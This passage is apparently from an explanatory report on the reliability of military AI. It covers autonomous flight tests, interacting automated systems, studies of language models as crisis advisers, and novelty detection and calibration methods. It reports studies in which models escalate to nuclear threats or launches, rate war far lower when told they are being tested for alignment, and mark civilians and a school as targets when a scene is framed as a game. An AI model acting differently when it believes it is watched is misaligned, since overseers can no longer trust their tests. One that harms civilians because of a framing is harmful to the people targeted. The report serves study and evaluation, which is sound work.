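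Two later test campaigns examined some of these issues. In Have Remy, flown in autumn 2025, agents had to evade missiles. Engineers trained dozens of them in simplified, randomised simulations and put the best through increasingly realistic ones. At least five then flew the X-62A on about half a dozen flights. Participants told Aerospace America that the skills had carried over to real flight, though the missiles were simulated and the project did not set out to measure how many the agents could avoid. To go left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, lifting the crew out of their seats, instead of banking left and pulling the nose up. The turn may have been a good way to evade a missile, but it shows that people can fail to predict even competent behaviour.

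In the Have Heat tests of April 2026, an agent steered the X-62A towards a real T-38 jet using live data from an infrared sensor. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* notes that earlier tests had relied more on simulated target information. The aircraft completed 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. This is progress on perception, but intercepting a jet over a test range is much easier than fighting a pilot who jams sensors and, like the opponents of the Go programs, looks for weaknesses in the policy.

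Such agents will still be trained mainly in simulation. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) explains that data from real aircraft are scarce, expensive and often classified, and that more of what an agent learns carries over to real flight when the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are closer to the real ones. An air force can measure its own aircraft and correct the simulator, as the X-62A team did, but it has much less data on enemy missiles and tactics. Override software can keep an aircraft within fixed flight limits, but it does not correct the simulator's model of the enemy.

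### Systems that pass their tests separately

Agents that work well alone may work badly together. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* notes that research on larger formations still rewards agents individually, so each agent's reward contains no information about its allies. Two drones could each learn to dodge missiles well but collide with each other while dodging.

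An army can test its own systems together, but the number of combinations grows quickly as it adds systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs, before counting groups of three or more. An update to one system changes nine of those pairs. Engineers sometimes updated the X-62A's software while the aircraft was waiting to take off.

Automated systems interacted badly in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe, according to *Crash Cart* by Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which investigated the crash with the Securities and Exchange Commission. One firm then used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time (WatersTechnology,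 *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*).

The rule is reasonable when high volume means many buyers. But volume also rises when other programs pass the same contracts back and forth. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If trading among other programs then pushes the volume to 20,000, it sells 1,800, even if no new buyer wants to keep them. The selling program followed its rule throughout, yet the disruption spread to other markets within minutes. Many traders withdrew, and with few buyers left, some securities traded at absurd prices, according to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, an outline of the regulators' findings.

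Military systems could form a similar loop. Suppose two rival armies each have a system that sends up 12 drones for every 10 it detects across the border. In a test with 10 simulated enemy drones, each system sends up 12, as its designers intended. If the two systems face each other, 10 drones lead to 12, then to about 14, and after ten responses to about 62. If each sent up 8 for every 10, the number would fall to about 1 after ten responses. The exchange grows whenever the product of the two response rates (drones sent up per drone detected) exceeds 1, and neither army knows the other's rate.

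The comparison with the flash crash is weak in several respects. Trading programs can place orders in a fraction of a second without anyone approving each one. Aircraft and ships take minutes or hours to move, and people still approve most strikes, so commanders have more chances to interrupt the feedback loop. The trading programs also shared one market and received the same price and volume data. Rival armies observe each other through sensors that miss things and raise false alarms, which could slow an escalation or start one. The selling program followed a fixed rule, so the crash is evidence about how automated systems interact, not about how learned policies behave under distribution shift.

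In other respects, such a failure was less dangerous in the market than it would be in war. An exchange can halt trading for everyone and cancel absurd trades afterwards, but nobody can pause both sides of a war or undo a strike. Regulators could also reconstruct what had happened from the trading records of all the firms involved. An army can study only its own side of an engagement, and it cannot test its system against the enemy's beforehand.

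## How consistent are large language models as military advisers?

Engineers who build a radar classifier know which scenes they trained it on, so they can tell which new scenes are unfamiliar. A large language model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, and further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Developers do not disclose most of the text, so outsiders cannot tell which situations are unfamiliar to the model. The text probably includes histories of the Cuban Missile Crisis, textbooks on deterrence, thrillers and rules for war games, but a commander who asks about a new blockade cannot find out whether it resembles anything there. Even a complete list of the texts might not be enough, because a crisis can involve familiar places and weapons and still differ in the fact that decides its outcome.

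Armed forces already want large language models to help prepare decisions. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, lists US contracts for such systems, including Thunderforge, a project to draft operations plans and play out possible courses of action.

Since researchers cannot measure unfamiliarity directly, they check whether a model's advice changes when it should not. They ask the same question several times, alter wording that has no bearing on the crisis, or follow the model through a long exchange. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that a pattern of answers counts as a model's tendency only if it persists across such changes. A consistent model may still give bad advice, such as recommending a strike every time, but an army can discover this in testing. If rewording the question changes the advice, a test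 with one wording is a much weaker guide to the advice officers will get.

### Asking the same question again

Language models usually give varied answers because the software picks each word partly at random, using probabilities the model computes for every possible next word. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely words. Lowering it makes answers more repeatable, but hides cases where other words were almost as likely.

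In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations in a war game. Most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. That year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China war game and found that the models could be more aggressive. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) describes five models that gave advice in free-form text. Each model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning as well as phrasing.

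Those models are obsolete, but newer ones vary too. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country faced the decision and adding sentences about the stakes. They gave each of eight models every prompt five times, shuffling the order of the options. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or it could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

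A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Even a model that gave its most common answer 84.5% of the time on every prompt would give it five times in a row on only 43% of them (0.845⁵ ≈ 0.43). But at least four of that model's answers would agree on about 83% of prompts, and the real figure was 67%, so the advice was quite stable for some crises and very unstable for others.

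On 24% of escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The figure was 13% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42% for China's DeepSeek-V3.2. Almost all the nuclear answers were threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of responses. Shuffling the order of the options explains little of the variation, because the models chose each of the five positions about equally often.

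Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation prompts, giving the same answer in all five runs on 72% of them, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Consistency also depended on the subject. On whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, the answer was nearly always no, and all five runs agreed on 99% of prompts.

The models' advice also varied greatly with the country they were advising. They chose nuclear options in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This may be appropriate, since real nuclear doctrines differ, and the models' explanations sometimes cited China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen's team could not say how much of the difference was justified, because their scenarios have no correct answers.

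### Changing the wording

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether the language of a question affects a model's advice. Nine models advised Alpha, a fictional country with nuclear weapons, against Beta, which had none. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds and asked each model only for the final move. In the prompt, Touchent described a strategy game, told the model to win and did not mention civilians. Launching a nuclear weapon guaranteed victory without retaliation.

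The table shows how often four of the models launched, as a share of 30 runs. Neither side was ahead in the even game, while in the other Alpha was certain to win without launching.

| Model | Even game, English | Even game, Japanese | Alpha already winning, English | Alpha already winning, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 17% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
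| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3 consistently tended to launch, which a tester could discover in a few runs. This tendency may reflect obedience as much as aggression, since the models were prompted to win and launching secured victory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded differently depending on the language, even though the strategic facts were the same.

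A poor translation could have caused some of the difference, so Touchent also kept the prompt in English and changed only the language in which Sonnet was told to reason. With Alpha already winning, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The same English prompt without any instruction about reasoning had led to launches in 40% of runs. An officer might well ask for written analysis to get more careful advice, and would have no reason to expect the request to more than double the rate of nuclear launches.

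Telling models that they were being tested had the opposite effect in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026). Twenty models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Chupilkin set five factors to high or low: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one added sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

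The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12, mainly because success and public support counted for less. Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the weight of civilian deaths.

Models that interpret images can be just as sensitive to how a scene is described. For *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), the model-testing company Vals AI built a virtual battlefield set in eastern Ukraine and asked 14 models to mark targets in images from almost 200 camera positions. The scenes included soldiers and armoured vehicles, as well as civilians, journalists and ambulances. The researchers described the scene as real in some tests and as a computer game in others.

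*AI Against the Rules of War* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its answers about supposedly real scenes and 75% of its answers about games. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 6% and 92%. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half the models complied immediately and almost all did when told the task was for a game.

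Vals AI also used real satellite images of Minab, taken before the strike on the school there. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) gives the results of 32 trials per condition. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of trials without the game description and 72% with it, a difference of one trial. GPT-6 Astra marked the school in none of the trials without the description and in 28% of those with it.

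Opus therefore showed a steady tendency to mark targets, while Astra's behaviour depended on the description. These figures mostly measure willingness to do the task, and Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy. A marked object in the drone images could be a tank, although Vals AI reports that models often marked civilians and ambulances. The researchers also changed the visual style of the images in some comparisons, so the description may not explain the whole effect.

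It is reasonable for a model to treat a game differently, since nobody gets hurt in one. But often the only evidence that a scenario is a game is the user's claim. An army also has the opposite worry, that a model will refuse a lawful task because of how an operator phrased it.

Vals AI thought that delays and limited onboard computing made general-purpose models impractical for live targeting. It was more concerned that people could use them to label battlefield footage for training other systems. A detector trained on those labels could reproduce the language model's mistakes, just as a detector trained on an analyst's labels could reproduce the analyst's.

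### Long exchanges and deadlines

In a long exchange, a model's earlier answers become part of its next input. An early mistake can therefore lead to others, much as a drone's wrong turn can take it into unfamiliar surroundings. Drinkall ran 90 multi-turn simulations in which GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 commanded nations in conflict. He scored each possible target by the civilian harm an attack would cause. The average score of the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

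Testing only the opening moves would have missed this rise. But the conflict changed from turn to turn, so the models may have been responding to events rather than to the length of the exchange. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by giving a fresh copy of the model the situation from a late turn without the preceding conversation.

Every model in Drinkall's simulations broke the laws of war by attacking civilian objects, and the rates of such breaches ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. Unlike the rise over time, this is a difference between models that an army could measure before choosing one.

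Answers may also become more consistent as a crisis goes on. In the 2024 experiment with free-form advice, answers to the same prompt varied less in the second stage of the war game, perhaps because fewer choices remained. Advice could therefore become more consistent while also becoming more harmful.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each model chose an action without seeing its opponent's choice. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored as 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores.

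GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four games that had no deadline but won six of the eight that did. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175, which meant nuclear posturing, to 900, a level above threatening a strategic nuclear strike. It never chose all-out war, which was 1,000 on the scale. It reached that level twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more violent one, which raised its choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000.

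This change isn't necessarily an error. A player about to lose on the final turn has good reason to gamble, and Payne's rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further. Even so, anyone who had seen GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have predicted its behaviour under a deadline badly. Gemini made a similar mistake in two games, citing GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2's final attack. Payne used different scenarios for games with and without deadlines, so the scenarios may explain some of the change.

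No model chose a concession in any of the 21 games, although the list of actions included eight kinds, from a minimal one to complete surrender. An adviser that never suggests a concession is predictable, but it leaves out an option that leaders may need to end a crisis.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

In a 2025 US Air Force experiment called DASH-2, teams had two weeks to build software tools that matched aircraft and weapons to targets. The tools produced 10 plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the tools' plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes a general's example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor without allowing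 for cloud.

Neither article says that the tools were language models, so DASH-2 is evidence about AI planning in general. The example also points more to a factor missing from the software, which engineers can add, than to an unfamiliar situation.

The U.S. Department of War was more positive. It said the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. The Department's account is compatible with the general's if human plans often fail too.

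Results from the next round, DASH-3, suggest that they do. In the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official says 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. Human planners typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable. Breaking Defense (2026) also reports that at least one tool made fewer errors than people. The comparison favours the software because it sets the best tool against typical human performance, and the Air Force has not given the average for all the tools.

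A low error rate can also leave many errors when software produces plans in bulk. Two companies in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. If 97% of 6,000 were viable, staff would have to find the 180 that were not.

### Would the results carry over to real use?

A model that launches a missile in a board game might advise a real government differently, because nothing is at stake in the game and an army would give the model intelligence reports and its own instructions. Jensen and colleagues accept this objection to war games and recommend testing each complete system separately. The artificial setting could make models look either safer or more dangerous than they are, so researchers cannot apply one standard correction. Chupilkin's sentence about testing made models less likely to start a war, while the game description in the Vals AI test made some far more likely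 to mark targets.

Newer models may also behave differently. Payne, Touchent and Jensen's team all tested GPT-5.2, and several generations have followed it. But Chupilkin still found sensitivity to wording in GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and Vals AI found it in GPT-6 Astra. These researchers used different tests, so their results do not show whether the problem is shrinking. Chupilkin also warns that a company can change a model without notice, which would make an army's earlier tests out of date.

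Human advisers are inconsistent too. Jensen's team collected no human answers for comparison, partly because experts can disagree sharply, so nobody knows whether a panel of strategists would do better than 43%. Inconsistency alone therefore doesn't show that a model is a worse adviser than a person. But an officer who asks a model only once can't tell that another run might have produced a different recommendation.

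Software could submit the question to the model several times in different words and show the officer all the answers. This would reveal unstable advice, but not a bad recommendation that the model makes every time. Mistral Large 3 launched in all 30 English runs of Touchent's game when Alpha was already certain to win, so repeating the question would only have made the advice look more reliable.

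## Can a system tell when an input is unlike its training data?

Out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs unlike a system's training data, so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the input to a person. These methods work well on inputs that look nothing like the training data and much less well on unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble it.

A detector gives each input a novelty score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets out this rule for a standard collection of tests. Engineers often choose the threshold so that 5% of familiar inputs cause false alarms, and they can check that rate on held-out data. To measure how many novel inputs the detector catches, they need examples of such inputs, and in war the most dangerous ones may be those nobody has photographed.

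### Four kinds of novelty score

The simplest detectors raise an alarm when the classifier's confidence in its top answer is low. They miss many novel inputs, because networks can assign very high confidence to inputs far from their training data. Energy scores improve on this because they are based on the overall level of the raw class scores, which the classifier turns into probabilities. With two classes, raw scores of 10 and 8 give the first class a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 2 and 0, because the probabilities depend only on the difference. But the second pair is much lower overall, which suggests that the input matched neither class well.

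Other detectors measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Features are the numbers a network has reduced an image to just before its final layer, and images of the same class usually have similar ones. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new image's features are from a class average, relative to how much they normally vary. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated feature has one of 10, a gap of 5 units is large for the first and small for the second. Nearest-neighbour detectors instead measure the distance to the features of the closest training images. Neither method can detect a new type of vehicle if the network never learned a feature that distinguishes it from known ones.

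Density models estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution. A related method trains a network to compress and rebuild familiar images, then flags images that it rebuilds badly. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), a detector based on an image generator averaged 74% over nine pairs of datasets but scored 39% on one of them, below the 50% expected from guessing. A detector using Mahalanobis distance in the features of DINOv3, a large foundation model, averaged 99%.

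The last kind of score comes from an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task. The more they disagree about an input, the more likely it is to be unfamiliar. D'Amour's copies of one network, for instance, disagreed about twice as often on objects in unusual settings. But models trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut. If they all recognise a tank by the ground beneath it, they may agree on a wrong answer.

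No single kind of score is always best. In *CORE* (2026), Mahalanobis distance did worst of five common scores on a small network, with an average AUROC of 66% compared with 78% for plain confidence. On larger, more recent networks, versions of it are often the best choice.

### Novel objects that look familiar

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on novel images of varying difficulty, using a classifier trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images as novel, the best detector for each set missed 1.2% of the images in a set of plant photographs and 16.9% of those in NINCO, whose makers had checked it by hand for known classes.

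The hardest test used 655 images that showed none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes but that its labellers had mistakenly assigned to one. For example, a Denison barb, a small striped fish, was labelled as an electric ray. The best detector missed 65.0% of these images. This understates the miss rate an army should expect, because the researchers picked the best detector after seeing the results, and an army would have to choose one beforehand.

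Rozumnyi's team also tested models that compare an image with written names. The best model missed about 51% of the unfamiliar objects when given thousands of names of plausible look-alikes, and 6% when given the names of the objects actually in the test. Analysts could improve detection by listing the farm machines and lorries that resemble military vehicles, but they cannot list an enemy vehicle they have never heard of. For radar, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) notes that datasets cover few vehicle types and that models in use will inevitably encounter others.

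A detector fitted to examples of novel inputs can look better than it is. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A linear detector that used all of the network's features reached an AUROC of 94.5% when the novel test images came from a dataset it had been fitted on, but 74.7% when they came from a new one. A score fitted to no novel images reached 80.8%. On ImageNet the fitted detector kept a small advantage, at 91.7% against 89.1%, but it would have scored 98.9% on the usual test. An army that fits a detector to last month's decoys and tests it on other pictures of the same decoys would get a similarly inflated result.

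### Most alarms can be false

When novel objects are rare, even a good novelty detector raises mostly false alarms, like the vehicle detector in a mostly civilian town. Suppose a drone's camera picks out 1,000 objects, 10 of them novel. A detector that catches 95% of novel objects flags 9 or 10 of them. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it also flags about 50 of the 990 familiar objects, so only about one alarm in six is right. The table also includes a detector that catches 35% of novel objects, the rate in Rozumnyi's hardest test, and a case in which novel objects are more common.

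| Novel objects in 1,000 | Share caught | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 10 | 35% | 3.5 | 49.5 | 7% |
| 100 | 95% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 100 | 35% | 35 | 45 | 44% |

A stricter threshold would cut the false alarms but let more novel objects through.

The total number of alarms can be more informative than any single alarm. With no novel objects, this detector raises about 50 alarms per 1,000 objects, and that number usually varies by only about 7 by chance. If a tenth of the objects are novel, even the weaker detector raises 80. An army could therefore learn that conditions have changed without knowing which objects are new. This calculation assumes that the objects are independent, however, and a drone that films the same unusual barn 30 times will also produce many alarms.

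### Alarms do not measure accuracy

A system can classify an unfamiliar input correctly. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested this for the US Navy and Air Force in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained radar classifiers on simulated images of ten vehicle types, with heavy random noise added, and set a nearest-neighbour detector to flag about 1% of such images. They then examined four of the classifiers closely.

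The detector correctly flagged every photograph of a household object and image of pure noise. It also flagged between 48% and 92% of the simulated images without the added noise, although the classifiers handled those well. On real radar images, where accuracy was lower, it flagged only 16% to 32%. On images from a steeper angle, the classifier with the most alarms was also the most accurate of the four. A commander who judged accuracy by the number of alarms would have trusted the software more on the real images than on the simulated ones, even though it was less accurate on the real images.

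A novelty score is also a poor guide to its own reliability. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured how much a detector's score for an input would change if its engineers had collected different reference images. For a class with n reference images, the typical change is roughly σ/√n, where σ is the spread of that class's features in the direction of the input. If two vehicle types had the same spread, scores involving the one with 80 reference images would typically change almost eight times as much as scores involving the one with 4,700.

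Nine of the 11 common uncertainty scores tested tended to be higher for the more stable verdicts. Withholding the verdicts that one of these nine scores marked as most doubtful was a worse way to avoid unstable verdicts than withholding verdicts at random.

### Calibration under shift

A system could also use its stated confidence to decide when to abstain, provided that the confidence is calibrated. Kang and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer and deduct 4 for a wrong one, so answering gains points on average only when the chance of being right exceeds 80%. The US Air Force missile classifier was overconfident, so it would have answered and lost an average of about 2.75 points per identification.

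Engineers can correct miscalibration after training. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all the class scores by one number, T, chosen to make confidence match accuracy as closely as possible on held-out data. In a two-class model, if one class scores 4 points higher than the other, the model is 98% confident in it, and T = 2 lowers this to 88%. The class with the highest score stays the same.

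The correction works only as well as the held-out data match the conditions of use. Suppose that, among images given 88% confidence, the system classifies 88% correctly in clear weather but only 60% in haze. T is the same for every image, so it cannot correct for the haze. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a large 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, in which corrections made after training were inadequate under distribution shift and ensembles performed better.

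For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new medical scanners and new locations. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models were the best calibrated overall, meaning that their confidence most closely matched their accuracy. For single models, adding a few unrelated images to the data used to correct confidence scores helped most. But methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar images, so engineers may have to choose which conditions to favour.

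*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that newer models tend to be underconfident on familiar images. A shift that lowers their accuracy can therefore bring it closer to their confidence, but a large enough fall in accuracy would still leave them overconfident.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. The guarantee holds for any model, even a badly calibrated one.

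Suppose the engineers will accept an error rate α of 10%. They take 99 labelled images that the model has not trained on and give each an error score, such as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label. They use the 90th smallest score as a cutoff. For a new image, the software outputs every label whose error score is no higher than the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.8 and the model gives "tank" 70%, "truck" 25% and "bus" 5%, the set is {tank, truck}, so an operator can see that two labels remain possible.

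The proof takes one step. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its true label's error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, ignoring ties. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true label. In general,

P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof requires the images to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Ninety-nine images from summer followed by one from winter do not meet this condition. An image of a vehicle type missing from the list of labels does not meet it either, and no set can contain that vehicle's correct label.

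Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over all inputs. If 95% of vehicles are civilian, the sets can meet the target while containing the right label for 94% of civilian vehicles and only 20% of military ones.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extended the guarantee to that kind of shift. The paper's method weights each calibration example by how common its kind of input is in use relative to the calibration data. If snow appears in 10% of the calibration images and 50% of those in use, each snowy image gets a weight of 5 and each of the others about 0.56. The method then sets the cutoff using the weighted scores and the new image's weight.

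They tested the method on measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting restored coverage to 90.8%, but the researchers had created the shift and so knew the exact weights. An army would have to estimate the weights from many unlabelled images of the new conditions. Weighting also makes the data less informative. By the usual rule of thumb, 100 images weighted as in the snow example provide only as much information as about 36 unweighted ones. Weighting cannot correct for snow if the calibration data contain no images of it.

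### A guarantee for the long run

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption about where the data come from. Their method adjusts the size of the sets as errors come in. Let αₜ be the error level it uses for input t, and let errₜ be 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it did not. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.0005, which makes them smaller. The level stays steady when there is one miss for every nine successes, which is the 10% error rate the engineers asked for. A larger γ adapts faster but makes the sets swing more in size.

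Gibbs and Candès proved that after T inputs, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

If the level starts at 10%, this comes to 181/T. The error rate could be as high as 28% after 1,000 inputs and almost 12% after 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of inputs, including one an enemy chose. In tests on share prices, the method kept its coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed level failed badly for one of the companies.

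But the guarantee holds only on average over the stream of data, so it does not protect any single decision. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the ordinary guarantee for this reason. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 1,800 easy inputs during a quiet month, then miss it for the next 200 during an attack. The overall error rate is exactly 10%, as guaranteed. The quiet month also makes the attack more dangerous, because every success shrinks the later sets and it would take many misses to enlarge them again.

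The update also requires prompt feedback on whether each set was right. A share price is public the next day, but an army may take weeks to learn what a drone filmed, or never find out. It is also more likely to inspect the vehicles it struck than those it left alone, so the errors it learns about may not be typical.

### When detection cannot be learned

Training a detector on more familiar data will not always improve it. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines methods that learn only from familiar data but must work for a range of possible novel data. It defines detection as learnable if some method's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training data grow, at a rate that holds across that range.

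Researchers have proved that detecting inputs unlike the training data is impossible in general when familiar and novel inputs overlap. Suppose a new enemy vehicle looks exactly like a civilian van from above. The best decision about such an image depends on how common the new vehicle is, and data collected before it appeared contain no information about that.

Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues proved that, without overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a picture of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ forms, so the result is of little practical help. The results are better when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, which fits the benchmark scores. Fang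 and colleagues conclude that no single detector should be expected to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this theory too pessimistic because detectors work reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, in which the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. This helps explain why detectors often succeed, but an army that does not know which case it is in cannot tell when it has enough data.

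### What a detector can add to a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Those conditions form the system's operating envelope, and the argument holds only within it. Hodge and colleagues see detection as a way to notice when a system has left the envelope. Before deployment, a detector can also reveal gaps in the training data, which engineers can fill with new data or avoid by narrowing the envelope.

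Hodge's team recommend setting measurable requirements, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". Rozumnyi's results suggest that the requirements should also specify which kinds of novel input the detector must catch, since a detector that catches 99% of one kind may catch 35% of another. Hodge's team also found that few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and fewer still report the worst case, which is the figure that matters for a drone approaching its target.

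They also warn against assuming that a novel input is unsafe. A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should work normally in one with black ceilings, but a detector may raise an alarm throughout the building. A familiar-looking input can also lead to a dangerous error. A detector can therefore help show that the system is operating in the conditions its engineers tested, but the engineers need separate evidence that the system is accurate in those conditions.

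### After an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause and the time available. If an image is blurred, a surveillance drone can circle and take another. If the image is sharp but the vehicle is unknown, another image may not help, so the software should withhold its label and send the image to an analyst. A lasting rise in alarms across many drones is a reason to restrict the software's use until engineers have tested it in the new conditions and, if necessary, retrained it.

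Each of these responses needs a fallback that is safe in the situation. A drone searching an empty field can fly on, but one in the last second of its approach may have no harmless place to divert to. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what the system will do after an alarm at each stage of a mission, and account for false alarms as well as missed ones. If abstaining means abandoning the attack, a system with a 5% false alarm rate will abandon one in 20 attacks on familiar targets.

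An enemy can also exploit the way a system handles unfamiliar inputs. If the software does not label objects that look unfamiliar, a crew can protect its tank by making it look strange, which may be easier than making it look like a bus. Sending every such image to an analyst helps only until the enemy produces more strange objects than the analysts can check.

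## Can training prepare a system for conditions it has not met?

Training can prepare a system for new conditions that its engineers foresee and can imitate, but it does much less for conditions nobody thought of. Most methods either add variety to the training data or change the quantity that training minimises. Ukraine relies more on collecting data from the new conditions and retraining quickly.

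### Broader data and altered copies

The simplest remedy is to gather examples from more places, seasons and sensors. Engineers can also augment the data they have by making altered copies of images and keeping the labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, cropped photographs at random, mirrored them, shifted their colours and turned a tenth of them grey. They think of augmentation as "feature removal". A model trained on images of the same truck in many colours can no longer rely on colour to recognise it.

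Augmentation helps only if it removes a feature that would mislead the model once it is deployed. Shifting the colours does not stop a model from recognising a tank by the ground beneath it, though pasting the tank onto other backgrounds might. The altered image also has to be one that could occur. A mirrored photograph of a truck still looks like a truck, but flipping a radar image can put the vehicle's shadow on the side facing the radar, where no real shadow falls.

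### Simulated radar images

An army that cannot collect images of an enemy vehicle from every side can simulate them instead. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) used 3D models from the internet to simulate radar images of the ten MSTAR vehicles. Their simulator calculated the radar echoes and produced 21,600 images in under ten minutes on one graphics card.

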